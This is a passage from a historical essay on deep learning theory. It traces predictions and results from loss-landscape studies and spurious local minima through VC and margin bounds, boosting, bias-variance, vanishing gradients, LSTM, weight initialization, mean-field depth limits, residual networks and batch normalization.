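Goodfellow and colleagues ran a more direct test. They measured the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights θ₀ to its final weights θ₁, at points (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ with α from 0 to 1. In seven models, the loss mostly decreased smoothly along this line. They checked one network at 200 points, and then again within the first and last hundredth of the line, and found no hidden bumps. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had a low barrier near the start. One generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, but SGD had gone around it.

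Training doesn't follow this line, and researchers can draw it only after training has found the other end. Goodfellow and colleagues also chose models that already performed well, and acknowledged that SGD might work only on problems without obstacles. Jonathan Frankle repeated the test in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020). The result held on MNIST, but in larger modern networks the loss stayed high along most of the line and dropped only near the end. Lines drawn from a slightly later point in training crossed a barrier. The smooth slope was therefore partly due to the small size of the problems tested.

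Goodfellow and colleagues had also found a barrier on the straight line between two separately trained solutions, which suggests that the solutions lie in separate valleys. In 2018 two groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, showed that curved paths can avoid the barrier. Garipov's group joined two fixed solutions with a path that had one adjustable bend, then trained the bend to lower the loss at random points along the path. For modern image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both groups found paths on which the loss stayed nearly as low as at the ends.

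The two-weight network shows how extra units can open such a path. To get from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), w₁ has to pass through zero, where the output is 0 and the loss is 1, so every path crosses a barrier. With a second hidden unit, the output at x = 1 becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the incoming weights and b₁ and b₂ the outgoing ones. If the vectors a and b both start at (1, 0) and rotate together through 180 degrees to (−1, 0), the sum stays at 1 throughout, so the loss stays at zero. Halfway round, the second unit produces the whole output. Rumelhart and colleagues had this kind of detour in mind in 1986.

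The 2018 paths connect solutions that training had already found. They are no evidence that poor minima don't exist elsewhere.

### Traps in small networks

Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, constructed small datasets that produce strongly suboptimal local minima. Any ReLU network can also get stuck in a simpler way, when its biases are so negative that no hidden unit is active on any example. The network then gives the same output for every example, and small changes to the hidden weights have no effect.

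Those cases need special data or an unusual starting point. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found poor local minima without either. They drew inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution and generated the target outputs with a network of k ReLU units whose weight vectors were orthogonal. They then trained another network with k units to reproduce those outputs, so a perfect solution existed. They proved, with computer assistance, that poor local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in one, and did so more often as k grew. Auer and colleagues' reassuring result about data that a model can fit perfectly therefore doesn't extend from one unit to several.

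Most of the failures disappeared when the learner had slightly more units than the network it was imitating. So the worry about local minima was reasonable for networks with no spare capacity, but mistaken for the larger networks that engineers came to use.

### Proofs for very wide networks

From 2018, theorists could prove that gradient descent succeeds when the network is wide enough. Simon Du and colleagues studied such networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on squared error, where no two training inputs are parallel. They proved that with random starting weights and small steps, the training loss falls to zero at an exponential rate.

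The proof tracks the list of errors on the n examples, e, instead of the weights. With very small steps, e changes at the rate −He, where H is an n × n matrix. Its entry for two examples measures how far a step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. If every eigenvalue of H stays above some positive number λ, the squared length of e shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2λt). In a very wide network, the random starting weights make every eigenvalue of H positive enough to meet this condition, and each weight then moves so little during training that H hardly changes. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song proved a similar result for deep networks, as did Du with other colleagues.

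These theorems prove that non-convexity doesn't in principle prevent successful training, even with nonlinear units and almost arbitrary data. But they don't explain the training of ordinary networks. The first of Du's proofs requires a width that grows as n⁶, where n is the number of training examples, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would require more than 10²⁸ units. The proofs also depend on the weights barely moving (the neural tangent kernel regime), whereas the hidden units of practical networks often change substantially during training. And because the proofs hold for any labels, including random ones, they don't show that a trained network will do well on new examples. The theorems also came too late to be forecasts, since engineers already knew that large networks could reach zero training error.

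### A failure that theory predicted

Theorists correctly predicted that gradient-based training can fail on parity, the problem that Minsky and Papert had used against perceptrons. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah, 2017) examines a version in which each input is a random list of d bits. The label is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of 1s in a certain subset of positions is even or odd, and the learner has to predict it without being told the subset.

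With squared error, the slope for a weight depends on the labels only through the average, over all inputs, of the label times g, where g is the sensitivity of the output to that weight. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the labels for any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these averages for all 2ᵈ labelings therefore add up to at most G², the average of g². For a typical subset, the part of the slope that depends on the labels is then at most about G/2^(d/2).

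For 8 bits the signal is G/16, and Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks to compute parities of up to eight bits. For 30 bits it is G/32,768. A slope estimated from m random examples has noise of about G/√m, so a learner would need around a billion examples per step to detect a signal that small. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a network with 10d hidden units learned small parities but did no better than guessing at 30 bits.

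This argument does not involve local minima, and the network was large enough to represent the answer. Gaussian elimination can find the subset from little more than d examples, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2. The proofs of Du and Allen-Zhu guarantee that a very wide network can fit a sample of parities perfectly, but the network could still do no better than chance on new inputs.

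The prediction also came early, in 1993, when Michael Kearns proved that any learner that uses only approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many of them to learn parities. Gradient descent with noisy slopes is such a learner. Unlike the hardness theorem for three units, this result applies to the kind of method people use, and it covers typical parities instead of specially constructed data. It doesn't extend to parities over two or three positions, which gradient descent can learn, because there are far fewer of them. For example, 30 bits have only 4,060 subsets of three.

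## Capacity bounds and the expectation of overfitting, 1989 to 1998

A network that fits a sample of parities perfectly but does no better than chance on new inputs has only memorized its examples. In the 1990s, many researchers expected large networks to do the same with ordinary data, because a network with more weights than examples seems able to memorize them. This expectation drew on a theory that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis first published in the Soviet Union in 1968, in a paper introduced by Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013). Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured the capacity of a class of functions, such as all the functions that one network can compute with different weights.

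### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

For example, a perceptron that takes the two coordinates of a point in the plane outputs yes on one side of a straight line. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be labeled in eight ways, and a suitable line produces each labeling, so the class shatters these points. It can't shatter any set of four. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If the points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, which is the exclusive-or problem again. The VC dimension is therefore 3, the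 same as the number of parameters (two weights and a threshold).

A model's VC dimension can differ from its number of parameters. The functions that output 1 when sin(ax) is positive have a single parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of suitably high frequency can fit any labels on any number of well-chosen points. For neural networks, the known bounds on the VC dimension grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, as Bartlett notes in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*.

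### From capacity to a guarantee

If someone picks a function before seeing any data, its error on m random examples is an ordinary sample average. The chance that its test error is more than ε above its training error is at most e^(−2mε²). But training picks the function after seeing the examples, and may pick one that fits them by luck. If there are N functions to choose from, the chance that even one of them is so misleading is at most N times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a guarantee that holds for all N functions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

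test error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With 1,000 functions, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.01, so test error is at most one percentage point above training error.

A network with continuous weights can compute infinitely many functions, but there are only so many ways for them to label m examples. If the VC dimension d is smaller than m, the number of labelings is at most (em/d)ᵈ, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to use a count of this kind in place of N. Bartlett gives the standard result as

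test error ≤ training error + √((c/m)(d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ)))

where c is a constant. The term with d is the price of choosing from a rich class, and ln(1/δ) allows for an unlucky sample. Both shrink in importance as m grows. This is a uniform convergence bound, because it covers every function in the class. It also holds for any source of data, provided that the training and test examples come independently from the same one.

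A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can compute at most 2^32,000,000 different functions. With 50,000 training examples, the first formula limits test error to at most 1,490 percentage points above training error, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%. Using the VC dimension barely helps. If d is a million, √(d/m) is about 4.5, or 450 percentage points, even without the constant and the logarithm. By the same rough calculation, reducing the bound to 5 points would take 400 million examples.

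### An upper limit read as a forecast

Both guarantees are vacuous, so they give no reason to expect the network to fail, but some other theorems did seem to. In 1989 Eric Baum and David Haussler proved that if a network of threshold units with W weights fits about W/ε examples nearly perfectly, ignoring a logarithmic factor, it will very probably have a test error below ε. For an error of 10 percent, that is about ten examples per weight. They also proved a partial converse, that with fewer than on the order of W/ε examples, any learning method will fail on some distributions of data. The converse is a worst-case result, like Klee and Minty's theorem about the simplex method, and nobody had shown that photographs or handwriting resemble those distributions.

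Vapnik's practical advice also encouraged the pessimistic reading. He recommended enlarging the class of functions until the sum of the training error and the capacity term is as small as possible. As the class grows, the training error falls and the capacity term rises, so their sum follows a U-shaped curve. This is a sensible way to find the best guarantee. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) draws the classical picture with that curve labelled as both the bound and, approximately, the test loss. Treating the bound as an estimate of the test loss turns a guarantee into a prediction that larger networks will do worse. Belkin quotes a popular textbook's claim that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

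### Bias, variance and built-in structure

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, also made a pessimistic forecast, but their argument was about how much a trained network depends on the particular examples it receives. They knew that the sample sizes from VC theory were prohibitively large and called this "a kind of 'worst case analysis'".

Suppose the right output for some input is 5, and two equally likely training sets lead to networks that output 3 and 9. The average output is 6, so the bias, the difference between the average output and the right one, is 1. The variance, the average squared distance from the average output, is 9. The squared bias plus the variance equals the average squared error, (4 + 16)/2 = 10. This equality holds for any learner, with an extra term if the right outputs are themselves noisy. A learner that ignores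 its data has no variance but probably a large bias. A very flexible learner can have little bias, but its outputs may vary widely from one training set to another.

Geman and colleagues measured both on handwritten digits from twelve people. They shrank the images to 16 × 16 black or white pixels and made the task harder by flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. For most network sizes, they trained 50 networks, each on 200 digits, and tested them on 600 others. Bias mostly fell and variance mostly rose as they added hidden units, but variance dipped in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to incomplete training, since they stopped each network at the point where its total error was lowest. The largest had 24 hidden units and therefore about 6,400 weights, 32 for every training example. (Researchers later gave the name double descent to a related pattern, in which test error falls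 again once networks are more than large enough to fit their data.)

Geman and colleagues used this trade-off to argue that general-purpose networks could not learn hard perceptual tasks. In theory, a network that grows slowly enough with its training set will approach the best possible performance on any task. But images have so many dimensions that no realistic training set covers them, so the network must extrapolate. Geman and colleagues saw no reason why it should do so correctly. They wrote that a "sufficiently large training set" for recognizing characters in all styles, sizes and lighting conditions existed "only in theory". Their remedy was to build in the important generalizations. To illustrate this, they classified digits by their nearest neighbours in the training set, measuring distance first by the number of differing pixels and then by how far one image had to be deformed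 to match the other. The second measure gave much better results.

The identity is a theorem and still holds, and a learner still needs some inductive bias to generalize at all. The convolutional networks that later succeeded at vision have a helpful bias because they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. But the forecast that large enough training sets would be out of reach was wrong. Engineers collected millions of labelled images, and by 2020 a Google team could match the best convolutional networks with a transformer that had little built-in knowledge of images, after training it on about 300 million of them. That result does support the claim that less built-in structure requires more data. Church (2022), in *Emerging trends*, observes that networks kept growing despite the "curse of dimensionality" on which the 1992 argument relied.

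Geman and colleagues also doubted that hidden units with trained weights would do much better than fixed alternatives such as Gaussian kernels. In vision and speech, learned features turned out to do much better.

### Breiman's questions and AdaBoost

By the mid-1990s, people who trained neural networks knew that large networks often did well with few training examples. In a 1995 note about refereeing papers for the field's main conference, the statistician Leo Breiman listed questions that theory had left open. The first, which Belkin quotes, was "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" Breiman also asked what their effective number of parameters was, why backpropagation didn't lead to poor local minima, and when to stop training.

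The clearest contrary evidence came from a different method, AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995. It combines many classifiers, such as decision trees, by a weighted vote. All training examples start with equal weight. In each round, AdaBoost trains a new classifier on the weighted examples and gives it a larger vote if its weighted error is lower. It then increases the weight of the examples the classifier got wrong. If the weighted error was 25 percent, those examples triple in weight relative to the others, so they make up half the total weight in the next round.

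Freund and Schapire had derived a bound in which test error exceeds training error by at most about √(Td/m), where T is the number of rounds of boosting, d is the VC dimension of the individual classifiers, and m is the number of training examples. Schapire, Freund and colleagues wrote in *Boosting the Margin* (1998) that this analysis "predicts" an eventual rise in test error, and that the prediction was "clearly incorrect" in their experiments. On a set of images of letters, a single decision tree had a test error of 13.8 percent. After five rounds of AdaBoost, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4 percent. After 1,000 rounds, the combined trees had more than two million nodes, and the test error had fallen to 3.1 percent. These results didn't violate the bound, since an upper limit on error can rise while the error falls, but Freund and Schapire had read their own bound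 as a forecast.

Schapire and colleagues explained the result through margins. If the votes add up to 1, the margin of a training example is the total vote for the right answer minus the largest vote for any wrong one. A vote of 0.75 to 0.25 gives a margin of 0.5. They proved that, with high probability and for every θ above zero,

test error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most θ) + about √(d/(mθ²))

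The number of rounds doesn't appear in the bound. The proof replaces the full vote with the vote of a small sample of trees, drawn at random in proportion to their voting weights. On an example with margin 0.5, a sample of 50 trees is wrong less than 0.2 percent of the time. When margins are large, a few trees can therefore closely approximate the vote of a great many. In the letter experiment, 7.7 percent of the training examples had margins below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100, so AdaBoost kept improving the margins after the training error had reached zero.

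This explanation came after the fact, and Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds were too loose for numerical predictions. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested the idea with arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost he designed to make the smallest margin as large as possible. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but had a higher test error in almost every case.

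Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, reproduced Breiman's finding on five datasets. On a dataset of radar signals, arc-gv's test error was 7.69 percent and AdaBoost's was 3.46 percent. They pointed out that the margin bound also depends on d, the complexity of the trees. Breiman had given every tree the same number of leaves, but arc-gv chose deeper trees, which overfit more easily. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, but it fits some cases better than others. When distinguishing the digit 1 from 7, arc-gv made almost twice as many errors as AdaBoost (1.76 percent against 0.96), although its trees were hardly any deeper (7.47 levels on average against 7.41).

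When they restricted both methods to trees with a single split, AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five datasets. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three, but its average margins were far smaller on all five. The whole distribution of margins therefore matters, and the smallest margin is a poor summary of it. Gao and Zhou later proved a bound that reflects more of the distribution (*On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, 2010). Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues showed that the strongest bound of this type was nearly the best possible (*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, 2019). Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen then found that this bound still could not account for the performance of modern boosting programs, and proved a finer one that could (*Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, 2020). Researchers have kept the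 margin theory by repeatedly revising it, and the one clear prediction that Breiman drew from it was wrong.

### The size of the weights

Peter Bartlett had applied similar reasoning to neural networks. Earlier theory suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. In *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998), he proved that this is unnecessary if the weights are small.

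The theorem covers networks with ℓ layers of smooth, bounded units, in which the magnitudes of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. With n inputs of limited size and m training examples, the test error is at most the fraction of training examples that the network fails to classify correctly by a clear margin, plus a term of the order of

(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) × √(ln n / m)

where c is a constant. (The formula treats the required margin as fixed and leaves out some logarithms.) The number of hidden units is missing. A thousand units with output weights of 0.01 count the same as ten with output weights of 1, because in both cases the magnitudes add up to 10. As with boosting, a small random selection of units can stand in for a large weighted sum if the weights are small in total.

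Bartlett offered this as a plausible explanation of why networks with more weights than examples often generalized well. It also supported practitioners' existing habits of penalizing large weights and stopping training early. Numerically, the bound is little better than the VC bound. For two layers, the exponent on A is 3, so doubling A makes the last term eight times as large, and it takes 64 times as many examples to compensate. If A is 10 and c is only 1, the term stays above 100 percent until there are more than a million examples. For five layers, the exponent is 15. The qualitative claim that counting weights is a bad way to predict overfitting has held up much better, and Bartlett had a theorem to that effect more than a decade before very large networks became common.

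### Support vector machines and the Bell Labs digits

Margins also led to the support vector machine. Many researchers left neural networks for this convex method, which separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side.

Vapnik had devised the linear version in the 1960s. He later shared an office at Bell Labs with Isabelle Guyon, who tells the story in *Data Mining History*. Guyon's husband, Bernhard Boser, implemented the algorithm in 1991, during the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. It worked well, and Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs, which allow curved boundaries. Guyon proposed getting the same effect with a kernel, a function that compares two inputs directly. For example, squaring the dot product of two 256-pixel images is equivalent to comparing them on all 32,896 distinct products of two pixels, without calculating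 those products. Vapnik resisted at first because the kernel idea came from a rival team at his old institute in Russia.

Handwritten digits gave the group a good test of its methods. According to Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, a Bell Labs network misread 6 percent of digits from postal codes in 1988, while the researchers put the human error rate at 2.5 percent. Yann LeCun, who developed the group's convolutional networks, and Vapnik both contributed to *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), which compared the rival methods on a larger collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. A support vector machine and the convolutional network LeNet-4 each had an error rate of 1.1 percent, and a boosted vote of three LeNet-4 networks reached 0.7 percent.

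The tie counts against the 1992 argument. This support vector machine used a kernel that depends only on dot products, which don't change if the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way. It therefore had no built-in information that its inputs were images, yet it matched a network designed for them. The tie counts equally against judging a model by its number of parameters, since the kernel implicitly gave the machine far more parameters than there were examples. Capacity theory had helped produce an excellent method, even though its numerical guarantees were useless.

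Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* shows a written bet from 1995 between Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who headed the Bell Labs group. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical understanding of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, on the condition that he would still win if he found the explanation himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks of that kind. Hinton considers both men wrong. He thinks the networks were held back in the 1990s because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and the starting weights in deep networks were typically so small that the gradients died out. He does not blame the missing theory or any basic flaw in the networks.

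## Vanishing gradients and the scale of initial weights, 1991 to 2018

The dying gradients that Hinton blamed follow from the chain rule of calculus, and a student in Munich had worked out why in 1991.

### A product of many factors

Suppose each layer has a single unit, which computes y = f(wx + b) from the previous unit's output x. If x changes slightly, y changes by wf′ times as much, where f′ is the slope of f at wx + b. These factors multiply across layers. Backpropagation calculates the same product starting from the output, so the gradient for a weight near the input contains one such factor for every later layer.

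Early multilayer networks often used the logistic function, also called the sigmoid. Its slope at output y is y(1 − y), which is at most 0.25. With weights of 1, each layer cuts the gradient to a quarter or less. At most a thousandth of it is left after 5 layers, a millionth after 10, and 9 × 10⁻¹³ after 20. As a result, the weights in the first layers barely change during training, even though the last layers learn at a normal speed.

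Larger weights can cause the opposite problem, exploding gradients. With a weight of 6 and a bias of −3, an input of 0.5 gives a total of 0, an output of 0.5 and a factor of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Twenty such layers multiply the gradient by about 3,300, and the training steps become far too large. In a deep network, a small difference in the factor separates vanishing from exploding gradients. Over 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 leaves less than a thirty-thousandth of the gradient, and a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

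### Recurrent networks and LSTM

Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis was about recurrent networks, which have loops and read a sequence one item at a time. Each time step acts as another layer with the same weights, so a network that must connect two events 100 steps apart is in effect 100 layers deep. Researchers already knew that such networks were hard to train. Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* restates his analysis for layers with many units, where the gradient is a sum of products over all paths through the network. If there are n logistic units and no weight is larger than some w below 4/n, the gradient after q steps is at most n(nw/4)^q times its original size. For 100 units and weights of at most 0.02, this bound is about one ten-thousandth after 20 steps.

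The analysis also ruled out some obvious remedies. A larger learning rate doesn't help, because it increases the effects of recent and distant inputs by the same factor. Very large weights tend to push a unit's total input to where the logistic function is nearly flat, so f′ is close to zero. For a unit with no bias and an input of 0.5, the factor wf′ stays below 0.45 whatever the weight.

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (1994), Bengio, Simard and Frasconi found a trade-off between storing information for a long time and learning efficiently by gradient descent. To store something reliably, a network has to damp small disturbances, or noise will eventually erase the memory. But if each step halves a small change in the network's state, it also halves the gradient that passes back through that step. After 20 steps, about a millionth of each is left.

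Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed long short-term memory (LSTM) to avoid this decay. Its memory cells carry their value forward by adding to it, so the factor for each step is exactly 1, and the product over a thousand steps is still 1. An earlier design had also used addition, but irrelevant later inputs could corrupt the stored value. LSTM protects the value with gates, which are units whose outputs multiply the signals entering and leaving the cell. The gates learn when to open and close (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997, *Long Short-Term Memory*).

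One of their tests used two sequences that differed only in their first and last symbols, so a network had to remember the first symbol to predict the last. With a delay of 4 steps, an older gradient method called real-time recurrent learning succeeded in at most 78 percent of runs. With a delay of 10, it never succeeded, even after 5 million training sequences. LSTM succeeded in every run with a delay of 100, after about 5,000 sequences. In a harder version of the test, LSTM learned to handle a delay of 1,000 steps after 49,000 sequences.

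These were artificial tasks, and LSTM's inventors ran the comparison. Hochreiter also reports that methods without gradients, including guessing the weights at random, work well on simple problems with long delays. That supports the diagnosis, since suitable weights existed and gradient descent failed to find them. The failure was already familiar in 1991, so the theory deserves more credit for predicting what would fix it than for predicting the failure. LSTM later became a standard method for speech recognition and machine translation.

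### Choosing the starting weights

The first widely used remedy for ordinary deep networks came from experiment. From 2006, researchers used pre-training, in which they trained the layers one at a time on unlabelled data before training the whole network. Glorot and Bengio (2010) asked in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* why gradient descent from random starting weights did so poorly without pre-training.

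Glorot and Bengio derived a scale for the initial weights by following the variance of the signals through the layers. Suppose a unit has n inputs, each with mean zero and variance v, and its weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s. Each product of a weight and an input has variance sv, so the unit's total has variance nsv. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth step from −1 to 1, has a slope of 1 at zero and passes small totals on almost unchanged. A layer of such units therefore multiplies the variance by about ns, so the variance stays roughly constant if s = 1/n. The same calculation for gradients travelling backwards gives s = 1/m, where m is the number of units each input feeds into. Glorot and Bengio compromised on s = 2/(n + m).

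The usual rule at the time was to draw each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n), so each layer cuts the variance of the signal to a third. Over 20 layers, the typical size of the signal, which is the square root of its variance, shrinks by a factor of about 59,000.

Glorot and Bengio compared the two rules on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units. On a set of artificial images of geometric shapes, the new rule cut the test error from 27.15 to 15.60 percent. On CIFAR-10, it cut the error only from 55.9 to 52.92 percent. The new rule made little difference to networks that used softsign, a function that levels off more gradually than tanh. Those networks already reached an error of 16.27 percent on the shapes with the old rule. Networks of logistic units failed almost completely on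 the shapes, with an error of 82.61 percent.

The calculation assumes that the weights are independent of the signals and that the units are nearly linear. Glorot and Bengio pointed out that neither assumption holds once training begins. They found that under the old rule, gradients initially shrank towards the input, but this pattern reversed very quickly during learning. The theory therefore describes only the start of training, but a bad start may prevent a network from ever training well.

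ReLUs also helped. An active ReLU has a slope of 1, so unlike a logistic unit, it doesn't shrink the gradient. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio found in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that networks of these units could reach their best performance without pre-training if they had large labelled datasets.

### The factor of two

Glorot and Bengio's assumption of near-linear units is wrong for ReLU networks even before training. If a unit's total is equally likely to be positive or negative, the ReLU halves the signal's mean square. Each layer then multiplies the variance by ns/2, so s must be 2/n to keep it constant. He, Zhang and colleagues derived this rule in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) and compared it with the rule for linear units, s = 1/n.

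The missing factor of two compounds with depth. With s = 1/n, a signal shrinks by a factor of √2 in each layer, or about 2,000 times over 22 layers and 33,000 times over 30. Both rules worked in a 22-layer network for classifying photographs, though the error began to fall earlier with the new one. A 30-layer network trained with the new rule, but with the old one its gradients vanished and training stalled completely. The calculation predicts which rule should fail first as depth increases, but not the depth at which it fails.

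The same arithmetic explained why a team at Oxford had found networks with more than eight convolutional layers hard to train when all their starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that in one of the team's networks this choice made the gradient about 17,000 times too small by the time it had passed back from the tenth convolutional layer to the second.

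A deeper network that could be trained was not always more accurate. The 30-layer network misclassified 38.56 percent of test photographs, while a 14-layer network misclassified 33.82 percent with the new rule and 33.90 percent with the old one. He and colleagues made their best networks wider instead of deeper.

### Order, chaos and a predicted depth

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, developed a more general theory of signals in untrained networks. When layers are very wide, each unit's total input is a sum of many random terms, so its distribution is almost exactly Gaussian. They could therefore calculate, layer by layer, how large a signal would be and how similar the signals from two different inputs would be. In simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer, both quantities closely matched the calculations.

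The key quantity is χ, the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two very similar signals. If the weights have variance σ²/n, then

χ = σ² × (average of f′²)

where the average runs over the Gaussian totals. When χ is below 1, different inputs become more and more alike until the last layers can't tell them apart. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. When χ is above 1, the network is chaotic, and even nearly identical inputs end up far apart. The older rules for starting weights put a network on the boundary. Near-linear units have f′ close to 1, so χ = 1 requires a variance of 1/n. A ReLU's slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average of f′² is one half and the variance has to be 2/n.

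In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that χ is also the factor by which each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs fades over a characteristic depth of ξ = −1/ln χ layers, which is about 9.5 layers when χ is 0.9 and about 100 when χ is 0.99. On the boundary between the phases, ξ is infinite. Schoenholz and colleagues predicted that a network would be trainable only if it was not much deeper than ξ.

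Schoenholz and colleagues tested this on fully connected tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from a range of starting variances. Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about 6ξ, or roughly 57 layers when χ is 0.9. The limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the length of training or the variant of gradient descent. The factor of 6 came from the experiments, and they could not explain it. But the theory correctly predicted the shape of the limit, including how steeply it rises near the boundary.

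The theory made a bolder prediction that any amount of dropout, a method that randomly switches off some units at each training step to reduce overfitting, limits how deep a trainable network can be, whatever its initial weights. Two copies of the same input produce different signals if different units are off, so dropout removes the boundary and keeps ξ finite. In the experiments, switching off 1 percent of the units limited trainable networks to about 100 layers.

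### Ten thousand layers

The 2016 theory covered only fully connected networks, and some of its results fail for ReLU units, whose signals can grow without limit. Other researchers soon extended it, and *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) lists applications to convolutional, recurrent, LSTM and residual networks. The review describes the boundary as a necessary condition for training.

Keeping χ at 1 isn't always sufficient, because χ is only the average factor by which a layer multiplies squared lengths. Suppose every layer multiplies them by 1.5 in one direction and by 0.5 in another. The average is 1, but after 20 layers the squared length has grown by a factor of 3,300 in the first direction and shrunk to a millionth in the second. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect signals without changing their length. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical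 Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, found a way to generate such weights for convolutional networks. They trained a 4,000-layer network on MNIST from two sets of starting weights with the same variance. The network reached 95 percent accuracy after 10,000 steps with orthogonal weights, but was still below 60 percent after 90,000 steps with independent Gaussian weights.

On CIFAR-10, very deep networks with these weights fitted the training images perfectly but did worse on new images as depth increased. The theory suggested that this happened because a convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions in an image, so after many random layers only signals that are uniform across the image survive. Xiao and colleagues therefore set every filter's initial weights to zero except at its centre, which stops the layers from mixing neighbouring positions at the start of training. With this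 change, they trained a plain tanh network of 10,000 layers to 99 percent test accuracy on MNIST and 82 percent on CIFAR-10.

This is a striking success for a theory of untrained networks, although 82 percent was not a competitive score. Part of the shortfall came from shrinking the images early to save computation, and a 50-layer network without that step reached 89.9 percent. Accuracy stopped improving with depth somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers.

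### Residual connections and batch normalization

By then, engineers were already training networks with hundreds of layers by other methods, found largely through experiment. Later in 2015, He and the same three colleagues had introduced residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Each block then multiplies the gradient by 1 + F′ instead of F′, where F′ is the slope of the block's own layers. If F′ is 0.1, twenty blocks multiply the gradient by about 7, compared with 10⁻²⁰ without the additions. The 1991 analysis explains well why this design works, and LSTM's memory cells had used addition for the same reason, but nobody had used the analysis to derive the design for image networks. Xiao and colleagues found that their plain networks stopped improving with depth, so they suspected that residual connections improve what a network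 learns as well as making it trainable.

Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales each unit's total to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch of examples. The network then applies a learned scale and shift. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that every update to one layer changes the distribution of inputs to the next, which then has to adapt. They called this internal covariate shift and thought that batch normalization helped mainly by reducing it.

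In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation by adding random noise after each batch normalization layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The inputs to the layers became less stable than in a network without batch normalization, yet training went almost as well as with normal batch normalization. Adding the same noise to the network without batch normalization stopped it from training at all.

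They also measured the shift more directly, as the change in a layer's gradient when the layers before it are updated. Batch normalization often made this change larger. A 25-layer linear network had almost no shift without batch normalization. When it was added, the gradients before and after the update were nearly uncorrelated, yet the network trained much better.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that a gradient remains accurate over a longer step, and supported this with measurements and proofs. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts their evidence against the original explanation but suggests that the method also helps by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction. Both explanations came after the method was already widely used. Ioffe and Szegedy had also mentioned that batch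 normalization prevents vanishing and exploding gradients, and the noise experiment does not refute that claim.

### Why the predictions held

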